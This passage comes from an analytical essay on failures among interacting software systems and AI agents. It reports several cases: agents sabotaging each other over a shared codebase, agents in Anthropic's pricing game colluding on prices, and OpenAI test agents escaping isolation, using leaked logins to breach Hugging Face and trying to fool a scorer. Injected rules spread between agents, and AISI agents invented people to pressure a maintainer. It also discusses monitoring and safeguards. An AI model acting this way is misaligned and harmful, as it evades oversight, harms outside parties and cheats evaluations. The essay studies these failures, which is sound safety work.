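One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that ordinary engineering can handle such failures. Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored the database's address in under three hours. They had not yet identified the exact race condition, but they knew it could occur in any region, so they switched off the DNS automation worldwide, finishing at 5:38 a.m. They had a tested fix two days later. As of July 2026, this outage was the latest entry in AWS's public list of reports on major failures.

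Existing knowledge of race conditions seems to have helped more with the repair than with prevention. Engineers who knew about them could recognise one that night and remove it within days, but preventing the outage would have required someone to look for it in this particular program and keep looking as the code changed. The quick repair also depended on AWS owning every process involved, which let it read all the logs and freeze the whole system without asking anyone. After the 2010 crash, by contrast, regulators had to collect records in different formats from many exchanges and firms.

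General research can therefore exist for decades without protecting a given system. Anyone who expects early research on AI agents to prevent failures also has to explain who will apply it to each new product. But the case also gives little support for waiting until a first failure to begin safety work. AWS has reported no earlier, smaller instance of this race condition, so the first known failure was already serious.

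### Race conditions between AI agents

AI agents can fail in the same way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures in teams of agents that look like poor communication are really race conditions. They also argue that agents are especially prone to race conditions because a language model may take seconds or minutes to act on what it has read.

Suppose other processes change a shared file at random, once every ten minutes on average. A conventional program that takes a hundredth of a second between reading the file and acting on it has about one chance in 60,000 of using an outdated version. For an agent that takes two minutes, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. A fault that might go unnoticed for years in ordinary software could therefore appear on an agent's first day of use. It would also be much easier to catch when testing the agent.

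*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a race of about eight seconds between two agents. One had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software, and the other had to make a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services to repair before the copy existed, and the second copied the faulty version before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the copy was faulty. It would have been sound if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order.

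The standard remedies from database research worked badly when Lyu and colleagues tried them on ten sets of tasks designed to make agents clash. With locks, agents waited while others did their long reasoning, and finished only 4% faster than by working one at a time. When agents instead worked freely and started again after a clash, they were slower than when working one at a time and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that language models process. Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded.

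Their own method tells an agent when something it has read has changed, and lets the agent decide what to redo. It ran 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work one at a time, with almost the same accuracy. But it relies on the agents' judgement, and a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials. Decades of theory made the fault easy to identify, but the remedies still needed new research.

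### What AWS changed

AWS fixed the race before turning the automation back on, first in one region on 24 October and then in all regions by 28 October. It also promised to limit how much equipment a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, can take out of service when health checks fail. For EC2, it promised regular tests of the lease recovery and a way to slow new work when queues get long.

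AWS is also making a larger change, which will take longer. It is splitting DynamoDB into isolated units, each with its own DNS name and its own software to manage that name, so that one bad update can't cut off a whole region. AWS had been dividing up other parts of the service for years but had not yet reached DNS management. It can't finish until customers update their software.

The repair gives some support to the idea of waiting for AI tools. AWS's engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to help build the formal model and compare it with the code that had been running. The assistant found the differences that led to the race, along with others that were only simplifications in the model. In the logs, it mistook a failure at 11:49 p.m. for the start of the trouble, though that failure was an effect of the deletion a minute earlier. Such tools may well shorten the lead time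 for this kind of work, but here the engineers already knew there was a race to find.

### The five measures for the outage

AWS has not said when it began using the Enactors, but Howard said it had used their locking method for years. The gap between deployment and harm is therefore probably several years if measured from first use, though it could be much shorter if measured from the code change that introduced the race condition.

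How long a race condition goes unnoticed depends partly on how often it has a chance to occur. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new plan has a one in 100 million chance of triggering the failure, and that AWS produces one plan a minute in each of 30 regions. That is about 16 million plans a year, so the first failure would take about six years on average, and doubling the number of plans would halve the wait. Howard said that the race would never have come to light if AWS had generated fewer plans. Heavier use can therefore make the first failure happen sooner, even if the software doesn't change.

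The record lost all its addresses at once, so no person could have intervened between the deletion and the first failed connections.

AWS engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause of the outage, although Parametrix's monitors detected the outage within seconds and AWS's own alarms went off immediately. Howard's team alone received hundreds of alarms, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. They also had to work with the long random codes that the software used to identify plans.

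The response delay was 1 hour 47 minutes for the database and 13 hours 42 minutes for the whole outage. Many of the repair tools didn't work at first because they relied on the Enactors.

Once AWS knew which program to examine, it needed two days to prepare the fix and six more to install it everywhere. The isolated units, which would limit the damage from race conditions nobody has found yet, have already taken years.

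## AI agents placed in shared spaces in 2026

The programs in the earlier cases each did one narrow job, such as trading futures or recommending rents. The AI agents that people began connecting to each other in early 2026 can write messages, run programs and edit their own instructions, so they can interfere with each other in many more ways.

Evidence about AI agents in shared spaces comes from three settings. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was in real public use, but outsiders could seldom tell what its agents did unprompted. In a two-week trial, agents had working email and chat accounts, and researchers tried to make them fail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staged the same conflict 120 times with each of several models. Only Anthropic's experiment was designed to measure how often agents fail, and it measured those rates in a situation that Anthropic built.

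### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts, opened on 28 January 2026. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messages, files and other tools, and prompts it at intervals to check for tasks. More than 150,000 agents registered in the first three days (Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). Some claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans or announced that humanity was obsolete, and screenshots of their posts spread around the world.

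The best-documented failure was an ordinary security hole. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Wiz staff found within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. The database held access keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, a few of which contained keys to other services. A stranger could have taken over any account. Wiz traced the flaw to a single database setting, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found it independently. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

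The open database was not an interaction failure, because it would have been just as open if every account had belonged to a person or if no agent had ever replied to another.

### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own work

The database also listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and people could pose as agents when they posted. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 February that Gal Nagli of Wiz had concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures alone don't show that, because an owner could have left all 88 agents to run unattended.

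Registrations are also a poor guide to activity. With two co-authors, Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents.

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at when accounts posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular cycle, but a person can tell it to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. He treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between.

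These thresholds are rough. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts on a random fraction p of those occasions, with no person involved. Its score is √(1 − p). If it posts half the time, it scores 0.71, which puts it in the undecided group. It scores below 0.5 only if it posts more than three-quarters of the time.

Moltbook also went offline for 44 hours at the start of February because of the security breach. If the outage counted as a gap between posts, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for the whole fortnight would score just over 1. The 15.3% therefore probably underestimates the share of accounts that posted on a schedule. But posting on a schedule doesn't prove that an agent acted independently either, since its owner may have chosen the subject.

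Li used the shutdown to check his method. When the site returned, owners had to log their agents in again, so agents with attentive owners should have come back first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, far above their share of all accounts. That supports the link between irregular posting and human attention. Two other signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owners' profiles, had no significant relation to timing.

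Li then looked at who started six viral themes and traced none to a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the platform's own instructions had suggested one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, also found that several of the most widely shared screenshots led back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The viral posts are therefore weak evidence about how agents behave when left together.

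People probably also directed the largest case of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook, posting within a second of each other, which suggests that one operator ran them all. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

### Hostile instructions and thin conversation

Moltbook exposed agents to a danger that could lead to an interaction failure. Language models read instructions and information in the same form, so a post can contain text meant to make any agent that reads it do something its owner doesn't want. Li cites a study by the Simula Research Laboratory that found such text in 2.6% of Moltbook content. *When Agents Talk* (2026), which examined more than 228,000 posts, found that hostile material often appeared in mainstream communities, where agents would encounter it during routine activity.

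The replies suggest that most agents did not simply obey. In *Agents in the Wild* (2026), 4.9% of responses to attacks complied, 7.5% gave a warning or reported the attack, and 17% discussed it as a philosophical topic. A compliant reply doesn't show that the agent then did anything harmful on its owner's computer. *When Agents Talk* leaves for future research the question of when exposure leads to harm outside the site.

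A person who plants such text is attacking the agents, so the case falls outside the definition of an interaction failure. It would be closer to one if agents passed the instructions on among themselves and the damage grew with each step. There was little chance of that on Moltbook, because its agents hardly conversed. Even a site with a million agents can have very little of the mutual reaction that made the traders of May 2010 dangerous. Li found that 93.8% of comments on Moltbook were direct replies to a post, and that agents returned each other's comments 23 times less often than people do on human social networks. Another study he cites found that over 93% of comments received no reply.

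Meta bought Moltbook in March. An analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts it sampled from June to September, up from 6% for the ten busiest accounts during the viral phase. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the published limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48. By 1 October the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified owner.

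### Six agents and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which it is much clearer who did what, because the researchers kept the logs. They gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, and let them talk to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and the organisers encouraged the researchers to find ways to make the agents fail.

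In most of the failures, a single agent obeyed someone it should have refused. One agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a tester who was not its owner, and most of the emails had nothing to do with him. These are faults in single systems, because they would happen even if no other agent existed.

The test that led to a nine-day exchange began with a false alarm. Ash and Flux seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. The team then discovered that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, and decided to see whether it could produce a real loop.

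In one attempt, a tester asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code so that the two copies could compare. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it. The confusion ended after about six minutes without help.

In another, a tester told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days. In that time they designed a procedure for working together, and Flux set up a scheduled task with no end date to check for messages from Ash.

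Neither agent malfunctioned. As with the two booksellers, neither agent's rule included a limit. A person in place of either agent would have got bored and stopped, so this fits the definition of an interaction failure, though the harm was tiny. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words.

### Which failures needed a hostile person

| What happened | How it began | Did it need a hostile person? |
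|---|---|---|
| Ash and Flux answered each other for nine days | A tester told them to reply to each other | No |
| Flux mistook its own messages for a second copy's | A tester asked Ash to compare notes with Flux | No |
| Ash tried to get other agents to shut down | A tester altered a set of rules that Ash followed | Yes |
| Ash sent its contacts a false accusation | A tester posed as Ash's owner | Yes |
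| Doug and Mira shared a weak identity check | A tester claimed that their owner's accounts had been stolen | Yes, to do any harm |

Shapira and colleagues describe the nine-day exchange as an attack because a stranger could use it to run up an owner's costs. But an owner who wanted two agents to collaborate could easily give the same instruction in good faith, so such an exchange doesn't require an attacker.

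The case of the altered rules did involve a person deceiving an agent. A tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and kept the power to edit it. He later added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways, and on one of them Ash tried to make Flux shut down by emailing it. Though no one had asked it to, Ash also spread the attack to a second agent by sending the rules to Jarvis.

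The false accusation spread in a similar way. In a test after the two weeks had ended, a tester posing as Ash's owner told Ash to warn everyone about a supposedly dangerous man. Several researchers soon wrote in to ask about the message. The damage came from sending the message to people, so the agents' reactions to each other mattered little.

Doug and Mira's error would have been harder to notice. When a tester emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both refused to believe it and asked for confirmation through the owner's Discord account. If the story had been true, the impostor would have answered. The claim was false, so they reached the right conclusion, and each took the other's agreement as further support. Two checks that rely on the same evidence give little more assurance than one, which also matters for the idea of having AI systems check each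 other's safety research.

Contact between agents also helped. When a tester asked Doug and Mira to move files, Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents later read summaries of each other's work, and Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like manipulation. Mira said it would stop complying. In another test, an agent refused every version of a request to spread hostile instructions to other agents.

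The trial cannot show how common these failures would be. Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that certain failures were possible, which takes only one example of each. They did not record every failed attempt, so the success rate is unknown. The testers were also looking for failures, whereas most people who use agents are not. On the other hand, people started most of what these agents did, partly because the scheduled tasks often failed to run. Agents that work unattended for longer might have more trouble with each other.

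The trial also does not give an estimate of damage. The agents' machines were separate from the researchers' own, some of the private data was fictional, and owners were close enough to repair things. In one case, an owner had to reinstall his agent's email after the agent removed it to protect a stranger's secret. At a company, the same mistake could do far more damage, or careful access limits could prevent it.

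### Incompatible instructions on one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with no hostile human. Three copies of the same model shared a machine and had access to the same program, which each had to rewrite in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

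Conflict between the agents followed with every model tested. The agents interpreted each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine, and sometimes disguised harmful code as another agent's. Anthropic says this happened "quickly" but doesn't give a time in minutes.

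Each instruction was reasonable, and an agent working alone could have followed it without conflict. Three people giving such instructions in real life would have made an ordinary mistake that colleagues usually clear up by talking. The conflict came from the agents' responses to each other, so it is a clear interaction failure.

Anthropic sorted the endings into force, passivity (all but one agent gave up), truce (all the agents agreed on a way out, such as standing down) and no settlement.

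| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, mostly within two hours |

Of the 120 runs, 98% (all but two or three) ended in a truce. In many of the truces across models, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

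In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. On a machine that customers depended on, its actions might have caused damage before it reversed them. Anthropic warns that models with greater technical skill do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner.

Some truces would also have surprised the agents' users. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one contest, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour it. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions as agreed. This was better than endless sabotage, but none of the three users had approved the agreement.

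### Are newer models better at this?

Newer models did better in the conflict experiment, but results were more mixed in other tests by Anthropic. In one, groups of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were added to the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on each other's code and still had most of their changes accepted.

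Another test bears on the argument that single systems have to come first. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew some of the facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. For most models, being able to solve the problem alone was not enough to solve it reliably as a group.

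Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual models. Its results support that less firmly than the wording suggests, since its newer models often did much better. A handful of models from one company can't show whether the improvement came from greater ability or from changes in training. If greater ability was the cause, the problem may shrink without special effort, whereas changes in training take work.

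Training can make agents behave worse. Anderson describes how Claude models in a simulated business competition lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson also compares the conflict experiment with the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's test agents cooperated when they should have worked separately. Teaching agents to get along could make that kind of failure more likely.

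In a simpler failure, agents in one experiment had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, each agent set up programs that requested a turn as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one in 20,000. A single agent sending requests that often might have done little harm.

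Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents that could not communicate directly matched each other's prices to the penny on a public list. This resembles the earlier experiments with language models as sellers, which usually involved only two.

All these rates depend on the set-up. In the conflict experiment, every run gave the agents incompatible instructions and enough control of the machine to shut each other out. Nobody has published how often that happens at real companies, so the 98% rate and the rates for older models cannot be used to estimate how many incidents to expect. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't report how many cases it saw or what they cost. It also expects agents in real use to vary more than identical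 copies do, because they will have different histories and often different makers.

### The time measures that can be given

Moltbook's security flaw came to light three days after the site opened. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook's team closed the last hole just under three hours later, at 01:00 the next day. Both delays concern an insecure database, so we can learn little about agents from them. By early October 2026, no comparably serious harm from the agents' reactions to each other had come to light. If such harm ever comes, the deployment-to-harm gap for this kind of site will therefore be at least eight months.

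The researchers chose when to start the staged cases, so these cases cannot show how long after deployment harm occurs. They do give some idea of how quickly events unfold. Flux's confusion lasted six minutes, while the exchange between Ash and Flux lasted at least nine days. The conflicts over the codebase began early in a four-hour session. With the newer models, most of these conflicts ended within two hours, so someone who checked on the agents once a day would usually have discovered them only after they were over.

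How long a failure takes to detect tells us little when researchers are already watching. But the false alarm over Ash and Flux shows that an owner can misread a conversation between agents even while looking at it, since he shut down an agent to stop a loop that did not exist.

The time needed to develop safeguards probably varies widely. A limit on how many messages two agents may exchange needs no new research, and it would have ended the nine-day conversation on the first day. Getting agents to recognise conflicting instructions before they do any damage is harder. Anthropic's newer models usually settled the conflict eventually, but the company has not published how long that improvement took or what produced it.

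## The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's test agents, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents engaged in unsanctioned coordination, meaning that they worked together although OpenAI had put them in separate test environments to keep them apart. In Anthropic's experiment, agents sharing a machine had instead fought each other.

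The agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems by using both software flaws and login details that people had exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### From the first message to the breach

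The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a secret piece of text.

Agents at OpenAI had begun leaving each other messages two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and guessed that another agent might have it. All the agents downloaded software packages through a shared service, so it left a note there asking for the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. They did not yet have to break into anything, because they used the access OpenAI had given them for downloading packages.

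| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, and those on call advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the shared service unavailable |
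| 5–6 July | Staff discover that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach |

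The rebuilt service started with no messages, but agents were communicating through it within a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI had closed the security hole they used in June, and they found another way to leave notes. OpenAI points out that it had trained these agents while the earlier message board existed. They kept what they had learned after the board was erased.

When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages had stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those that shared data, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour arose from legitimate teamwork training, in which agents use an official channel and learn that helping each other is useful. This is some evidence that teaching agents to cooperate can make them cooperate where they shouldn't.

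The first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 60 hours after the first message on the rebuilt service. The last large theft in OpenAI's timeline came 44 hours after that first data left. By then many of the agents had stopped, all at around 01:30 on 12 July, and nobody has established why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after its own breach.

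### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

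They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Even if it had launched only 20,000, about 6% used the board.

These counts look fairly reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period they studied.

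The investigators' findings about why the agents acted and how well they worked together are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on other AI agents for much of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about and may have made their teamwork sound more impressive than it was. They cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

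The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Their limited scope matters more for the question of timing. Nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the warnings in May and June.

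### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and agents given these tasks often looked for ways to cheat. Using the message board, they found a method that gave the correct answer to any task. This took them four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), published under the same title.

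After reading the research paper that describes the test, the agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and fail those that had cheated. So instead of simply handing in the answers they already had, they set out to fool the scorer, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have got full marks with those answers.

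OpenAI describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60. An AI system sorted these reasons and nobody checked its work in detail, so the numbers are rough. The agents probably had both motives, with the scorer somewhat more important.

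The agents also spread their mistake about the scorer to one another. The board's founder told a newcomer with the same task that the scorer was strict, and the newcomer organised much of its later work around that claim. An agent working alone could have drawn the same conclusion from the paper, but the board gave new arrivals a ready-made problem, and hundreds of them worked on it before anyone had established that it existed.

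### How much the agents needed each other

Under the replacement test, if the agents had found no messages from each other on the shared service, much of the cheating would still have happened. On 8 May, before any message board existed, an agent tried by itself to get around the block on internet access. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually came across the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

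OpenAI's figures on the impossible tasks support this. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

A single agent working alone might also have been able to break into Hugging Face. One agent found both the first working login details, on 10 July, and the first way to extract internal data, the next morning. It probably began searching because another agent had asked for help on the board, but an agent could have thought of searching without that request.

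The agents' contact with each other had a much greater effect on the size of the attack. After the first extraction succeeded, an agent posted instructions for repeating it, and the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. A different agent made the next major advance that afternoon. Others divided up the work and shared what they stole, so late arrivals could start from everyone else's results.

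An agent working alone could not see how the scorer treated its answer, because its run ended when it submitted. On the board, agents with little time left agreed to submit and arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. One of these attempts revealed part of how OpenAI ran the scorer. The agents that volunteered gained nothing from this and risked failing their own tasks.

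Projects on the board could also continue after the agents that started them had stopped. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newer agent, which was allowed to run for much longer. While the newer agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to it.

Contact with each other also affected the agents' restraint. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." Another asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to a dataset. A second agent refused because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. Such restraint was rare. The investigators also found that at most six agents considered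 alerting a person, and none of them did so.

Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much teamwork helped the agents reach their goal. During the period they studied, the agents never found a general way past the scorer, and some of the coordination may have distracted them. Many spent time on mistaken theories about technical faults. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. But poor teamwork can still do a lot of damage, as the attack compromised a real company even though it was useless to the agents.

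The breach is therefore only partly an interaction failure. Individual agents were already prone to cheat, and one acting alone might have stolen something from Hugging Face. But the agents needed the board to mount an attack in which 700 of them built on each other's findings.

OpenAI's schedule also helped the board grow. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted messages, and after six hours the total was only 76. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI started new batches of agents. A pause between batches would have slowed recruitment even if nobody at OpenAI had known about the board.

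### A two-day attack after six weeks of warnings

The attack was too fast for occasional checks. Someone checking the agents daily would have seen the break-in once or twice before it was over. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that preventing another breach requires near-real-time detection.

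But the attack was not the first sign of trouble, and OpenAI had much longer to act on the earlier ones.

| Warning | Time before data left Hugging Face | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board, about 26 May | 6½ weeks | Agents were still using a board in late June |
| Alert on 27 June | 2 weeks | The test run continued |
| Staff find that agents had controlled the shared service, 5 July | 5 days | OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed tests on 7 July |

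The June alert was the most specific. Staff traced it to agents that were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A test of hacking ability is bound to produce suspicious activity, which may be why the alert didn't seem urgent.

In July, staff treated the takeover of the shared service mainly as a security flaw. They blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew the shared password and told the software's maker. These steps were sensible but did not address the agents' tendency to find each other and cooperate. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or how significant the messages were.

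OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, so judging the June decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be false alarms.

A short pause in June probably would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI stopped the tests for a while in early July, but the agents set up a new board soon after testing resumed. A pause would have needed to last until someone understood why the agents were cooperating and either changed their training or separated them properly. Even so, two weeks would have been enough to remove the shared service from the test environment. OpenAI blocked the agents' access to it on 20 July, the day it linked them to the breach at Hugging Face.

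Recognizing the problem early therefore mattered more than reacting quickly during the attack. Faster monitoring on 11 July might have reduced the damage, but staff had seen the message board two weeks earlier and let the run continue.

### Safeguards that were missing during the tests

The main model involved in the breach was an unreleased research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to offer to customers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is publicly available, but it was also running without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

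OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It tested them after the breach and found that its filters would have flagged the agents' work on the test. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each case OpenAI tried. The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could also reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside the test to less than a hundredth of its earlier level.

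The last claim is less reassuring when a company runs so many agents. If 700 agents join an attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves seven, and one agent was enough to find the first way into Hugging Face. But seven agents would have had far fewer results to share, so the damage might have fallen by more than a factor of a hundred. The filters and the reviewing model would also have given some protection against the remaining agents.

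OpenAI describes the results for the reviewing model and the product software as preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Wijk and colleagues did not study the safeguards, but they think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. When a test requires the filters to be off, protection has to come from the test environment and the people watching it.

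OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it had used mostly for its internal coding agents. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who receive the most serious alerts now have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This rule may matter more than the extra alerts, because in June an alert reached the staff on call and they let the run continue.

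### The British tests later that month

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the breach. A smaller case followed from 25 to 28 July, when agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also acted against real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond what AISI had intended. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI knew of no resulting real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

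The agents also coordinated across runs that AISI intended to be separate. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. As at OpenAI, the agents could coordinate without an official channel as long as one could write somewhere that another could read.

Coordination mattered much less in AISI's case than in the Hugging Face breach. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and the attack on the software project would have happened even if no other agent had existed. The case is good evidence that agents will try to coordinate without permission, but it provides little evidence about how much harm they do by coordinating.

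Coordination between agents can distort a safety test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates would normally be estimates of how often each model misbehaves on its own. But if agents in later runs used material from earlier ones, the runs were not independent, and one agent's behaviour may have raised the count for others.

Schneier (2026) concluded from the instructions AISI published that AISI's agents had found loopholes in the rules and had not broken them (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It is also unsure whether the agents always knew their targets were real.

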